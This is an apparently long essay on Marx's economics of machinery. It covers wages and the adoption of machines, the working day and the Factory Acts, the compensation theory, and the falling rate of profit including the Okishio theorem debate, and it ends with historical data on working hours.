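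Low wages delayed the power-loom but did not stop it. Marx dated the end of the hand-loom weavers to 1838, after several decades of decline. How long low wages can delay a machine depends on the size of the machine's advantage. Wages would have had to fall to a sixtieth of their level for Morton's 66 men to cost as little as his engine. Machines also become cheaper once other machines make them, as had begun to happen in England by the 1860s.

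The process can also run in reverse. If business grows and employers take on the unemployed, wages rise, and machines that did not pay before become worth buying. Ricardo had written that machinery often cannot be used until wages rise. Later in his chapter on Ricardo, Marx concluded that the machine is "a means to prevent a rise of labour", meaning a rise in wages. So low wages discourage machinery, and high wages lead employers to buy machines that push wages down again. Marx did not say at what level wages or automation would settle.

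### Machines as a weapon against strikes

Later in the same chapter, Marx gave employers a motive for using machines other than saving money. He thought one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 solely as weapons against workers' revolts, and he ranked the self-acting mule first among them. The mule was a spinning machine with a moving carriage. On the older type, a worker had to help run the carriage back in, but the self-acting mule did this on its own.

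Andrew Ure, who praised the factory system in an 1835 book, described the new mule as a creation "destined to restore order among the industrious classes". He said mill-owners who installed it could discharge most of the men and keep adolescents and children. Marx had made a similar point in his notebooks, writing that skilled workers could resist because employers needed their dexterity, and that unskilled replacements were easier to control. Because Ure was an enthusiast, his book is better evidence of what manufacturers hoped for than of what they got. Marx noted that in 1867 mills that spun fine yarn still needed a worker to help with the carriage.

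James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam-hammer, told the Trades' Union Commission that after the engineers' strikes of 1851 he had equipped his factory with self-acting machine tools that a boy could supervise. He cut the number of men from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably.

Because Nasmyth's profits rose, the tools probably passed the wage test too. The strikes explain why he installed them when he did, but his evidence does not show that he would have accepted a loss to be rid of the strikers. Two shorter examples in Marx's footnotes also link machinery to strikes without showing that the employer would have accepted a loss. The engineer William Fairbairn found several new uses for machinery because of strikes in his workshops. In the blown-glass bottle trade, where relations amounted to "a chronic strike", one Newcastle firm switched to pressed glass, made mostly by machine,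 and produced more than eight times the weight of glass it had before.

A machine that fails the wage test can still be worth buying if strikes are expensive enough. Suppose the farmer with the 20-shilling engine expects stoppages to cost him, on average, 6 shillings for every hour of work. An economist would add this to the cost of labour, so the men cost him 21 shillings instead of 15, and the engine is cheaper. Some employers might pay more than the extra 6 shillings to replace the men, because they want to give orders without having to bargain.

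Machinery can also strengthen workers. Ure himself pointed out that hand-workers were scattered and could seldom combine, whereas factory workers worked together in large numbers. When they went on strike, they lost only their wages, while the owner lost the return on much idle equipment. Marx copied this passage into his notebooks but was more interested in how Ure contradicted himself by blaming strikes both for hastening the spread of machinery and for slowing it. Both could be true, since a strike may convince an owner to order a machine and also delay its installation.

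Low wages can therefore give an employer a reason to keep well-organised workers even when their strikes are a reason to replace them. Installing one machine can also change the case for the next. If a mill-owner installs self-acting mules to defeat a strike and then employs adolescents in place of men, his wage bill falls. Another machine would then save him less in wages, and fewer experienced spinners would be left to strike against it.

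## What happens to the hours saved and the workers displaced, 1867

John Stuart Mill doubted that the mechanical inventions made so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". Marx quoted this at the start of his machinery chapter in *Capital* and replied that capitalists bought machines to make goods more cheaply and get more surplus labour, not to lighten work. He added in a footnote that Mill should have excluded people who live on others' labour, because machinery had greatly increased the number of "well-to-do idlers".

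A machine might shorten the working day even if an employer bought it to raise profits. Marx therefore needed to explain why the day had become longer in the factories he studied.

### Why machines lengthened the day

If a machine wears out only through use and lasts fifteen years at eight hours a day, it will last seven and a half years at sixteen. It makes the same quantity of goods over its life either way, but at sixteen hours a day the owner recovers its price and collects the same surplus in half the time.

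Speed matters because a machine can lose its value before it wears out. Marx called this "moral depreciation". It happens when someone builds the same machine for less or invents a better one. The mathematician Charles Babbage had described a frame for making patent net that cost £1,200 and sold a few years later for £60, although still in good repair. Net manufacturers began running their frames 24 hours a day instead of eight.

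The net-makers kept their machines running day and night with two sets of workers, which points to a gap in the argument that expensive machines lengthen the working day. The owner of an expensive machine has a reason to keep it running, but workers can take turns. Two crews working eight hours each would keep a machine going for sixteen. If the net-makers' two crews split the 24 hours evenly, each worked twelve.

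Hiring a second crew adds to the wage bill, however, while an extra hour from the first crew costs little or nothing if the employer pays by the day. Marx thought any employer would rather get a given amount of labour from fewer people if the cost was about the same. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1866 that the men in coal mines worked in two crews, each for eight hours. The boys who opened ventilation doors and carried coal had no second crew because of the expense, and their day usually lasted 14 or 15 hours, including the journey. Men and boys worked in the same mines, so the cost of the equipment cannot explain why the boys' day was longer.

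Marx also argued that employers lengthen the working day to make up for having fewer workers, without realising that this is the reason. His argument depends on his theory that only labour creates surplus value. If 24 workers each perform one hour of surplus labour a day, the employer gets 24 hours. Two workers minding a machine for twelve hours each could not provide more than that, even if they needed no wages. The cost of an idle machine is a simpler explanation, and employers did talk about it. A cotton manufacturer named Ashworth complained that a worker who left the mill made useless "a capital that has cost £100,000".

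Machines that needed less strength also let employers hire women and children. A family that had lived on one man's wage might now need the wages of four people. Together they might earn more than he had alone, but they did four days' work for it instead of one. So a family could lose free time even if nobody's working day became longer.

### More work in each hour

Once Parliament limited the working day, employers tried to get more out of each hour by running the machines faster and giving each worker more of them to mind. Workers could also speed up by themselves. In April 1844 Robert Gardner cut the day in his two large factories at Preston from twelve hours to eleven. In the weaving department nothing else changed. He paid weavers by the piece, so their wages measured their output, and their average weekly wage rose from 10s. 1½d. to 10s. 3½d. They were making slightly more cloth in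 a week that was a twelfth shorter, or about 11 per cent more in each hour.

Gardner saved an hour's coal and gas a day, and the weavers had an extra hour free at the same pay. Workers told a factory inspector that they worked "with more spirit" because they looked forward to leaving sooner. The weaving figures cover only the ten weeks after the change, when the novelty may have helped, but output at the two factories held up over about a year.

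To show that work had become harder, Marx cited figures from Lord Ashley, who was campaigning for shorter hours. Ashley told the House of Commons in 1844 that a worker following a pair of spinning mules walked 8 miles in a twelve-hour day in 1815, and 20 miles or more by 1832. Power-looms made 60 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute in 1819 and 140 in 1842.

These increases came before the Ten Hours Act of 1847, so the Act cannot have caused them. Marx wrote that longer days and harder work had gone together for half a century. The evidence from after the Act is less dramatic. Mule spindles turned 5,000 times a minute in 1839 and 6,000 in 1862, but faster spindles do not necessarily tire the spinner more. The number of machines per worker is a better guide to how hard people worked. An MP named Ferrand said in 1863 that a weaver who used to mind two looms with two helpers now minded three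 looms alone. Factory inspectors, who supported the shorter day, thought the strain of keeping up with the machines was probably one cause of deaths from lung disease.

Marx reckoned that workers did as much labour in one hour of the ten-hour day as in 1.2 hours of the twelve-hour day. By that estimate, they did twelve hours' labour in ten, and the employer lost nothing. The workers still had two more hours away from the mill, though they may have needed part of that time to recover. Marx expected the strain to force another cut in hours, and noted that Lancashire factory workers had started campaigning for an eight-hour day in 1867.

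### The carpet factory

Many economists of the period argued that a machine which replaces workers also frees enough capital to employ them again. Marx called this the theory of compensation and attributed it to James Mill, John Stuart Mill, J. R. McCulloch and Nassau Senior, among others.

Some of the economists Marx criticized were more careful than he suggested. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Senior allowed that machinery could lower general wages in two cases. In the first, people build machines instead of making goods for workers. In the second, a machine uses up goods that workers would have consumed, and uses more of them than it produces.

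Senior credited the first case to David Ricardo. Ricardo had at first believed that machinery would leave the demand for labour unchanged and that workers would share in the benefit of cheaper goods. In a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles* in 1821, he wrote that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to labourers. He said he had wrongly assumed that whenever a society's net income rose, its gross income would rise too. Net income, by which he meant profits and rents, can grow while gross income, which also has to cover wages, shrinks. According to the encyclopedia article *Machinery Question, The*, this reversal began a debate that is still going on.

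To test the theory, Marx imagined a carpet manufacturer who employs 100 men at £30 a year each and spends another £3,000 on raw material. He then dismisses 50 men and buys a machine.

| | Before | Machine costs £1,500 | Machine costs £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Wages | £3,000 | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Raw material | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Machinery | none | £1,500 | £1,000 |
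| Capital set free | | none | £500 |

If the machine costs £1,500, the manufacturer has spent the wages of 50 men on it and has nothing left to hire anyone with. The cheaper machine leaves £500, which would pay about 16 men. But they would also need materials and equipment. At the factory's new ratio of capital to workers, each job takes £110 of capital, so £500 would create four or five jobs.

Building the machine employs some engineers. Its price has to cover materials and the engineering firm's profit as well as wages, so at similar pay, building it employs fewer than 50 men for a year. The engineers then have no more work until the machine wears out or another carpet-maker orders one.

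But the machine's long life also weakens Marx's argument. If it lasted only a year, the manufacturer would spend £1,500 to save £1,500 and, because of the wage limit, would have no reason to buy it. If it lasts ten years, then from the second year the manufacturer saves £1,500 a year in wages and has to set aside only £150 a year for a replacement. The remaining £1,350 goes to the manufacturer as profit or, if competition lowers the price of carpets, to customers. Either may spend or invest it in a way that creates jobs.

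Marx replied that such jobs come from the investment of new capital, not from the money that used to pay the carpet-makers. The jobs may also go to other people, because a man who has spent years on one operation is worth little in another trade and competes for any vacancy with young people looking for their first job. Marx wrote that most of the displaced "starve and perish" in the meantime, but he gave no figure for how many found work.

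Other defenders of the theory thought that the £1,500 worth of food and clothing the 50 men no longer buy could support workers somewhere else. Marx answered that the sellers have lost 50 customers. Unless other buyers replace them, people who produce food and clothing lose work as well.

The economist Hobson, writing in 1893, argued that the effect on employment depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. He suggested that halving the price might treble or quadruple sales of one kind of goods but raise sales of another by only a fifth. If the labour needed to make each item also halved, quadrupled sales would double employment in the trade, while a rise of a fifth would cut it by 40 per cent. Russell's pins are an extreme case of the second kind.

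### Where new jobs appeared

Marx accepted that employment in a mechanised trade could grow past its old level. In one of his examples, a business with a capital of £500 employs 300 workers at £1 a week. Machinery reduces the share of capital spent on wages from three-fifths to one-fifth, so the business needs only 100 workers. If its capital grows to £1,500, it employs 300 again, and at £2,000 it employs 400.

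Machines in one trade can also create work in another. Cheap machine-spun yarn at first gave hand-loom weavers plenty of work. Around 1800 a family of four adults, with two children to wind the yarn, could earn £4 a week by working ten hours a day. People flocked into weaving, and Marx put the number of hand-loom weavers and their families at 800,000 when the power-loom displaced them.

The mills also needed more coal, iron and cotton. Marx linked their demand for cotton to the growth of slavery in the United States, where the number of enslaved people rose from 697,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1861. Growth in a supplying industry could therefore increase forced labour overseas without providing work for an English weaver.

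Marx used the 1861 census of England and Wales to measure employment in completely new industries. Gas, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways together employed 94,145 people, about 1 per cent of the eight million he counted as economically active. These industries were young, so the census could not show how many people they would eventually employ.

Domestic service was much bigger, with 1,208,648 people, 206 more than textile factories and mines combined. Marx argued that high productivity in industry made it possible to employ more and more people as servants. A single census cannot prove this, since wealthy households had kept servants long before there were factories. He gave a later figure only for male servants, who had been about one in nine of the total and whose number nearly doubled between 1861 and 1870. If he was right, some of the labour that machines saved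 went into giving richer families more free time.

In a later edition, Marx added figures for cotton factories in the United Kingdom up to 1868.

| | 1857 | 1861 | 1868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operatives | 379,213 | 451,569 | 401,064 |
| Spindles | 28.0 million | 30.4 million | 32.0 million |
| Power-looms | 298,847 | 399,992 | 379,329 |
| Spindles per operative | 74 | 67 | 80 |

Between 1861 and 1868 the mills lost 50,505 workers, or 11 per cent, while the number of spindles rose by 5 per cent. Marx attributed this to improvements in machinery during the American Civil War. But the war also cut off the supply of cotton, and in October 1862 about 60 per cent of the spindles were idle. Many small mills closed. The starting year also matters, because 1861 came at the end of a boom. From 1857 to 1868 the number of workers rose by 6 per cent and the number of spindles by 14 per cent, though 1857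 was a crisis year, so this comparison may overstate the industry's growth. Spindles per worker increased over both periods.

### Overwork and unemployment

In chapter 25 of *Capital*, Marx applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. If a country's capital grows from £6,000 to £18,000 while the share spent on wages falls from 50 per cent to 20, the wage bill rises from £3,000 to £3,600. Capital triples, but the demand for labour rises by only a fifth. If the number of people needing work grows faster than that, some remain without jobs and are part of what Marx called the surplus population, or industrial reserve army.

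Marx connected this reserve of unemployed workers with long hours. If an employer can lengthen the working day from ten hours to twelve, about 83 people can do the work of 100, and the rest lose their jobs. Competition from the unemployed then makes it harder for those still employed to refuse the longer day. So overwork and unemployment can exist in the same economy, each making the other worse.

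Marx also claimed that the reserve alone regulates the general movement of wages, which fall when it grows and rise when it shrinks. "Alone" is too strong even for Marx, who wrote elsewhere in *Capital* that wages depend partly on how well workers resist. He thought wages could rise as long as this did not slow investment. If profits suffered, employers would invest less and hire fewer people, and wages would fall again.

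Marx's example was English farming in the 1850s. War, railways, factories and mines drew labourers away from the countryside, and weekly wages in Wiltshire rose from 7s. to 8s. Farmers brought in more machinery, and Marx wrote that labourers were soon plentiful again, but he gave no later wages to show that the rise had been reversed. He also cited poor relief records, in which the number of paupers rose in every crisis and fell in every recovery. That fits a reserve that grows and shrinks with trade, but it does not establish his larger claim that the reserve grows as a society gets richer.

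Workers in what Marx called the surplus population did not necessarily have free time. He included young workers whom factories dismissed when they grew up, farm labourers ready to move to the towns, and people with very irregular work, many of whom sewed or made goods at home. When these irregular workers had work, they worked the longest hours for the lowest pay.

Marx thought that sharing work more sensibly would employ the whole reserve of unemployed workers. If everyone's work were cut to a reasonable amount "to-morrow morning", he wrote, England would have too few workers to keep production at its existing level. But Gardner's weavers produced as much in eleven hours as in twelve, so he had no need to hire anyone. A shorter day creates jobs only to the extent that workers do not make up the lost output by working faster, and Marx had just argued that employers would press them to do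 so.

### The shorter day as a condition of freedom

The Factory Acts were Marx's main evidence that workers could gain free time while employers still owned the factories, though only after a long fight. After the Ten Hours Act, some employers kept their mills open for up to fifteen hours and called people in and out, sometimes for half an hour at a time, until each had done ten hours' work. The breaks were too scattered to be much use. In February 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled that the wording of the law did not forbid this. Workers held angry meetings in Lancashire and Yorkshire, and in August Parliament passed a compromise that allowed women and young people to work 10½ hours on weekdays and 7½ on Saturdays, all with the same start, finish and mealtimes. This added half an hour to most of their working days, but they now knew when they could go home.

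Marx called the legal limit on the working day a "modest Magna Charta" that made clear when a worker's own time began. Inspectors wrote that the Factory Acts had made workers "masters of their own time" and were giving them the energy to seek political power.

There is also some evidence of how much pay workers would give up for this time. In 1848 an inspector met men whose weekly pay had fallen from 10s. to 7s. 6d. A general wage cut had taken 1s., and the shorter day had taken 1s. 6d., a sixth of the remaining 9s. Many of them told him they would still rather work ten hours, though he did not record how many disagreed.

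Marx thought laws could shorten the working day only so far, because no employer would agree to a day with no surplus labour in it. He thought a different society could shorten it further by cutting out useless work and dividing the rest among everyone able to do it. If 60 people in a group of 100 each work ten hours a day, all 100 could do the same work in six hours each.

Marx returned to the subject in a manuscript that Engels published in 1894 as part of *Capital Vol. III*. Chapter 48 compares two working days that each include three hours of surplus labour. The first has three hours of necessary labour and the second has nine. The first day is half as long, but its surplus hours can yield more if productivity is high enough.

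A few lines later he wrote that the "realm of freedom" begins only where work imposed by necessity ends. People will always have to produce what they need, and their needs will grow. They can organise this work together, with as little effort as possible and in decent conditions, but it remains a "realm of necessity". Freedom in the full sense means developing one's abilities for their own sake, and he wrote that "the shortening of the working-day is its basic prerequisite."

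In *Book proposal* (EconoSpeak, 2024), Tom Walker reads this passage together with Dilke's claim about the six-hour day. Marx's two examples are days of six and twelve hours, as in the pamphlet. But Marx had changed his mind about what must come first. In the Fragment, workers had to take control of the surplus before disposable time could grow for everyone. In 1866 the International Working Men's Association, to which Marx belonged, called a legal limit on the working day a "preliminary condition" of emancipation and proposed eight hours.

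## Machines and the rate of profit, 1864–1894

In the Fragment, Marx forecast that production for exchange would break down, but he did not explain how. He came closer to explaining it in a manuscript of 1864 and 1865, which Engels edited and published in 1894 as *Capital Vol. III*. He argued there that if workers alone create new value, firms that spend ever more on machines and ever less on wages will earn a smaller return on each pound they invest.

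Economists before Marx believed that the rate of profit fell over time. Adam Smith blamed competition between owners of capital, and Ricardo blamed the rising cost of growing food. Marx attributed the fall to the rising productivity of labour. If he was right, automation might slow down long before the work ran out, because low profits leave firms with less reason to invest. Low profits also give employers a reason to lengthen the working day.

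### The arithmetic of the fall

Marx's argument starts from the formula for the rate of profit, r:

r = s / (c + v)

Suppose a country's workers add 200 units of value a year, and neither their number nor their hours change. For simplicity, suppose firms use up all their machines and materials within the year.

| | Machines and materials (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus (s) | Rate of profit | Highest possible rate |
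|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 200% |
| More machinery | 400 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 50% |
| Cheaper goods for workers | 400 | 66.7 | 133.3 | 28.6% | 50% |
| Machinery at half the value | 200 | 66.7 | 133.3 | 50% | 100% |

The first two rows use Marx's own figures. Employers quadruple their spending on machines and materials, but the same workers provide the same surplus, so the rate of profit falls from 50 per cent to 20. In the third row, the goods that workers buy take a third less labour to make. Wages fall by a third in value, although workers consume as much as before, and the rate recovers to 28.6 per cent. In the last row, the machines and materials also take half as much labour to make, and the rate returns to 50 per cent.

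The last column shows what the rate of profit would be if workers could "live on air", as Marx put it. Wages would be zero and all 200 units of living labour would be surplus, so the rate can never exceed living labour divided by constant capital, or 200/c. If c rose to 800, the limit would be 25 per cent, and no cut in wages could restore the original 50 per cent. Cheaper machinery could, because it would lower c and so raise the limit.

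The rate of profit can fall even as employment and total profit rise. In another of Marx's examples, the workforce grows from two million to three million and total profit also rises by half. But constant capital grows from four million to fifteen million, so the rate of profit halves, from 33⅓ per cent to 16⅔ per cent. Marx thought that employment would normally grow as capital accumulated.

Marx also had to explain why firms would adopt machines that reduce their profits. In chapter 15 of *Capital Vol. III* he wrote that no capitalist does so voluntarily. The first firm to install a better machine has lower costs than its rivals but can sell at close to the old price, so its profit rises. Its rivals then have to install the machine too, the price falls, and the extra profit disappears. Marx argued that this leaves every firm with more capital per worker and a lower rate of profit than before.

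### What slows the fall

Marx thought the puzzle was why the rate of profit had not fallen faster, given how much machinery had spread in the previous thirty years. He answered with six counteracting influences in chapter 14 of *Capital Vol. III*, all of which support the rate of profit. They only indirectly affect how many workers lose their jobs to machines, by changing what workers or machines cost or how much firms invest.

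Longer hours and harder work produce more surplus from much the same equipment, and their effect on automation varies. If an extra hour costs the employer little, labour becomes cheaper and a new machine is harder to justify. But some ways of making people work harder need more machinery, as when a weaver has to mind more looms.

Marx called wages below the value of labour-power one of the most important checks on the fall in the rate of profit, but he gave them only two sentences because he thought they belonged in a study of competition. Because of the wage limit, low pay also discourages employers from adopting machines. Cheaper machinery helps profits recover too, but it gives employers a reason to replace more people. The same fall in price had happened with cotton. A factory spinner worked up far more of it than someone at a spinning wheel, but the value of that cotton had not grown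 in proportion because cotton had become cheaper.

The surplus population keeps some old trades working by hand and supplies cheap workers to new trades, especially those that make luxuries. The new trades begin with many workers and little machinery, pay below-average wages, and mechanise later. Their high profits raise the average rate of profit across the economy. Displaced workers who find jobs there earn less than before and gain no leisure.

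Foreign trade supplies cheaper food and materials, and Marx thought that investments in colonies could earn more partly because of forced labour. Trade also enlarges production at home, which brings in more machinery and eventually pushes the rate of profit down again. The growth of share capital matters because railway shareholders accepted dividends below the average rate of profit. Marx left the heavily mechanised railway companies out of that average, which would otherwise have been lower. Investors who accept a low return will pay for machinery that a factory owner would not buy.

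Crises can also restore profits. Failing firms sell their equipment cheaply, unemployed workers accept lower wages, and the surviving firms install new machines to cut costs. Marx called crises "momentary and forcible solutions" and expected the cycle to begin again on a larger scale, so this part of his theory describes repeated breakdowns but no final one.

### The advance that would cause a revolution

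In one passage of chapter 15, Marx considered an advance in productivity so large that it "would diminish the absolute number of labourers" and let the whole nation finish its work in less time. He expected a revolution to follow, because most people would be "out of the running".

Machines can reduce the number of workers or the hours each one works. Marx treated these two outcomes as one because he assumed that employers would keep the day long and dismiss people. He wrote that labour-power becomes redundant for capital once there is no need to employ it for 12 to 15 hours a day. That was an exaggeration even then, since English textile mills had run profitably on a legal day of about ten hours for more than a decade.

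This passage is the closest *Capital* comes to the Fragment's forecast, but here the cause is mass unemployment. The argument does not depend on the falling rate of profit, since people without work could revolt while profits were high. Marx also treated any fall in the number of workers as if it would exclude most of the population from work, which a fall from 30 million to 29 million would not do. He did not say how far employment would have to fall or why a revolt by the unemployed would succeed.

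In the same chapter Marx complained that capitalism produces too little machinery to employ every able-bodied person by the most productive methods. Employing everyone this way would have let them all work shorter hours. Firms stop investing when profit is too low, even if more machines would save people work.

### Okishio's theorem

The Japanese economist Okishio (1961), in *Technical changes and the rate of profit*, disputed the inference from one firm's gain to everyone's loss. His theorem is easiest to see in an imaginary economy that produces only corn. Farmers use corn as seed and as fuel for their machines, and pay each worker a tonne of it a year.

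| Tonnes of corn, for a harvest of 100 | Old method | New method | No workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and fuel | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Wages, at one tonne per worker | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Total cost | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Profit | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Rate of profit | 25% | 33% | 43% |

A farmer adopts the new method because it costs 75 tonnes instead of 80. When every farmer has adopted it, each still harvests 100 tonnes at a cost of 75, so the general rate of profit has risen from 25 per cent to 33.

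The ratio of machinery to labour has nevertheless risen, as Marx expected. Under the old method, 30 workers produced 50 tonnes more than the farm used up, so each tonne contained 0.6 of a year's labour. Under the new method, 15 workers produce a net 40 tonnes, so each tonne contains 0.375. Measured in labour, constant capital equalled living labour under the old method and is one and a half times living labour under the new one. Marx's limit on the rate of profit has therefore fallen from 100 per cent to 67 per cent, but the actual rate has risen.

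The limit can never force the rate of profit below 25 per cent in this economy. A farmer will not adopt a method that costs more than the old 80 tonnes, so seed and fuel cannot exceed 80 tonnes. Even if they reached 80 tonnes and wages were zero, the farmer would make a profit of 20 tonnes, or 25 per cent.

*Technical change and the profit rate* (Bowles 1981) gives a short proof, for an economy with many goods, that adopting a method that is cheaper at current prices raises the rate of profit. Prices p satisfy p = (1 + r)pM, where r is the rate of profit and the table M lists everything needed to make a unit of each good, including what the workers consume. Bowles takes the new method and increases one of its inputs until it costs as much as the old method. Adopting this altered method would change neither prices nor the rate of profit. The actual new method needs less of that input and no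 more of any other, so the rate of profit must be higher.

The theorem assumes that real wages stay the same, that competition gives every industry the same rate of profit, and that firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at existing prices. Under these assumptions, the new general rate of profit cannot be lower than the old one. It rises if the good made by the new method is used, directly or indirectly, in making all the others, and otherwise stays the same. Bowles also assumes one kind of labour, one product per industry, no scarce land, and no equipment that lasts more than one period. The last assumption excludes durable machines, but later economists extended the result to fixed capital.

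Bowles noted that none of this disproves a falling rate of profit, because real wages can rise. This matters for leisure because a shorter day at the same pay raises the hourly wage. The new method needs the work of 15 people. If the farmer kept all 30 on half-days at full pay, costs would be 90 tonnes and the rate of profit would drop to 11 per cent. With the new method, the farmer could keep the old rate of 25 per cent by spending 20 tonnes on wages, which would employ all 30 workers for half their old hours at two-thirds of their old pay. But the farmer would earn 33 per cent by dismissing half of the workers.

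Li, Gu and Liang looked for the effect in data on US non-financial companies from 1947 to 2018. They found that, after controlling for real wages, a rising ratio of constant capital to labour went with a higher rate of profit in the long run. This supports Okishio's account, although wages and machinery influence each other, so controlling for wages may not fully separate their effects.

Forty years after his original paper, Okishio conceded in *Competition and Production Prices* (2001) that his theorem has "no realistic meaning" if competition does not lead the economy to a new settled state, because the theorem compares one settled state with another. In the same article, he modelled competition without technical change and found that, under some conditions, all profit rates fall to zero.

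### Did Marx prove the law, and did he keep it?

In *Crisis Theory, the Law of the Tendency of the Profit Rate to Fall*, the Marx scholar Heinrich (2013) makes an objection that does not need Okishio's assumptions. Dividing the top and bottom of Marx's formula by wages gives r = (s/v) / (c/v + 1). Better machinery raises both s/v and c/v, and Marx never showed which rises faster. Between the first and last rows of the earlier table, s/v doubles and c/v triples, but the rate of profit is 50 per cent in both.

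Heinrich also rejects the argument from the limit. Two workers cannot supply as much surplus labour as 24 did, but employing them may also require less capital. The employer no longer pays wages to 22 people, and the extra machinery may cost more or less than those wages did.

Kliman, Freeman and colleagues (2013), in *The Unmaking of Marx's Capital*, reply that Heinrich's example requires total capital to shrink, while Marx was writing about capital that accumulates. In their example, a capital of 100 employs workers who add 10 units of value, so its profit cannot exceed 10 per cent. If it later employs only enough workers to add 4, the limit falls to 4 per cent. That is correct, but growing capital does not guarantee that living labour per unit of capital will fall. If machines become cheap enough, the value of capital can grow more slowly than employment even while the quantity of machinery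 grows faster.

Their main reply is that Marx never claimed that the rate must fall. He was explaining a fall that economists of his time accepted as fact, just as gravity explains why objects fall without implying that the moon must hit the earth. This reading protects the law from Heinrich's charge that it is unproved, but it also makes the law less useful for forecasting, because explaining falls when they occur is not enough to predict whether the next wave of automation will lower profits.

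Heinrich argues in *“Capital” after MEGA* that Marx gave up the law of the falling rate of profit. Marx last mentioned it in a letter of April 1868. In a long manuscript of 1875, he worked through many numerical cases and found several in which the rate of profit rose along with the ratio of constant to variable capital. He also wrote a note in his own copy of Volume I about larger capitals earning a higher rate of profit. Petith (2002), in *A Descriptive and Analytic Look at Marx's Own Explanations*, thinks Marx began to doubt the law earlier and realised his main attempt to explain it had failed.

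The note is weaker evidence than Heinrich suggests, because it compares a large and a small capital in the same branch of business, and Marx had always accepted that a firm with better machinery could earn more than its rivals. Kliman and colleagues cite letters in which Marx described the theoretical part of *Capital* as finished, but most date from 1865 to 1867, before the manuscript Heinrich relies on. In a letter of 1877, Marx said only that the unpublished volumes were still in rough form. He may have lost confidence in the law, but he never said so in any text that either side cites.

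### Prices that fall between buying and selling

Kliman and Freeman are among the defenders of the temporal single-system interpretation of Marx. They argue that a firm's costs depend on prices when it buys inputs, that its revenue depends on prices when it sells the product, and that prices can change in between. Okishio's calculation uses one set of prices for both costs and revenue.

Suppose corn costs £1 a tonne when the farmer with the new method spends £75, the price of 75 tonnes, on seed, fuel and wages. By harvest the price has fallen to 90p. The farmer sells 100 tonnes for £90 and makes a profit of £15, or 20 per cent of the outlay. That is less than the 25 per cent the old method earned at a steady price, although the farm now produces a larger physical surplus.

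Freeman and Kliman (2000), in *Two Concepts of Value, Two Rates of Profit, Two Laws of Motion*, regard such cases as refuting Okishio, because he said that the rate of profit could not fall, though they do not say that it must. *The Okishio Theorem*, an essay on the same side, accepts the mathematics and disputes only economists' conclusions from it.

If corn then stays at 90p, the next year's costs are £67.50, revenue is £90, and profit is back at 33 per cent. The price has to keep falling to hold the rate down. Freeman and Kliman think it can keep falling, because productivity keeps rising while an hour of labour always adds the same value. In their example, capital starts at 500, workers add 100 in every period, wages are zero, and the owners reinvest everything. The rate of profit falls from 20 per cent in the first period to 16.7 in the second and 14.3 in the third, and by the eleventh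 it is below 7.

Which calculation is more useful depends on the decision. A farmer who borrowed £75 still owes £75 after the price of corn has fallen, and the temporal calculation includes the resulting loss. Someone deciding whether to start a farm now will consider today's prices for seed and fuel, which Okishio's calculation uses.

### Profit without workers

The two sides disagree most sharply about an economy in which machines do all the work, shown in the last column of the corn table. Bowles did not discuss this case, but with labour set to zero the same equation gives a rate of profit of 43 per cent. The rate is positive as long as the farm produces more corn than it uses up.

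For Marx, no labour means no new value and no surplus value. Under Freeman and Kliman's rule, output produced without labour is worth only as much as its inputs. If a farmer puts in 70 tonnes worth £70 and harvests 100 tonnes, the harvest is also worth £70. The price falls from £1 to 70p a tonne, and the farmer has 30 more tonnes than before but no profit in value terms.

An economist who rejects the labour theory of value would call those 30 tonnes profit whether a person or a machine did the work, because they are what remains after the owner has paid all the costs. Competition could reduce the profit if anyone could set up the same farm, and landowners could claim part of it as rent if land were scarce, but neither depends on employing people. Marx's conclusion follows only if labour alone adds value, so the corn example cannot persuade anyone who does not already accept that premise.

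In Marx's theory, a single firm without workers can still make a profit, because competition evens out the rate of profit between industries and heavily mechanised firms receive part of the surplus that workers elsewhere produce. A highly profitable company with hardly any staff, including one that sells AI, is therefore not evidence against the theory. The barrier he described would appear only as labour disappeared from the economy as a whole.

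Owners would also have to sell their products when nobody was earning wages to buy them. In chapter 15, Marx dismissed the idea that capitalists could sell to one another for their own consumption, because their aim is to expand their capital. But they can also buy from one another to expand their capital. The corn farmers could sow all 30 extra tonnes and harvest more the next year, with no customers outside their own class.

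Those 30 tonnes are also what the 30 workers used to earn. The farmers could use them to pay every former worker the old wage for no work, but they would then have nothing left, whereas the old method left them 20 tonnes. If production without workers remains profitable, falling profits will not force the farmers to give up any of the 30 tonnes.

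## Why working hours fell and why the fall slowed, 1847–2026

Working hours have fallen since at least 1870, contrary to Marx's claim at the end of the Fragment's passage on disposable time that the most developed machinery forces people to work longer than they did with the crudest tools. In 1870, a full-time production worker in Germany worked about 3,284 hours, or 63 hours a week with no weeks off. In 2000, the average German worker worked 1,463 hours.

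These figures come from *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005), which combines a survey of firms published by the US Department of Labor in 1900 with later series for fourteen countries.

| Annual hours per worker | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 3,483 | 2,841 | 2,229 | 2,404 | 1,851 | 1,547 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
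| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| Canada | 2,845 | 2,868 | 2,354 | 2,111 | 1,874 | 1,825 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |

Before 1950 the figures cover full-time production workers outside farming, and from 1950 they cover everyone with a job, including part-timers. For Denmark, the two methods differ by 17 hours in 1950 and by 161 in 2000, so the growth of part-time work accounts for some of the later fall.

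The decline was uneven over time and between countries. British working hours fell by less than 4 per cent in the 43 years before the First World War, then by 15 per cent in the next 16 years. Canadian hours were slightly longer in 1913 than in 1870. Between 1973 and 2000, hours fell by 22 per cent in France and 19 per cent in Germany, but by only 3 per cent in the United States.

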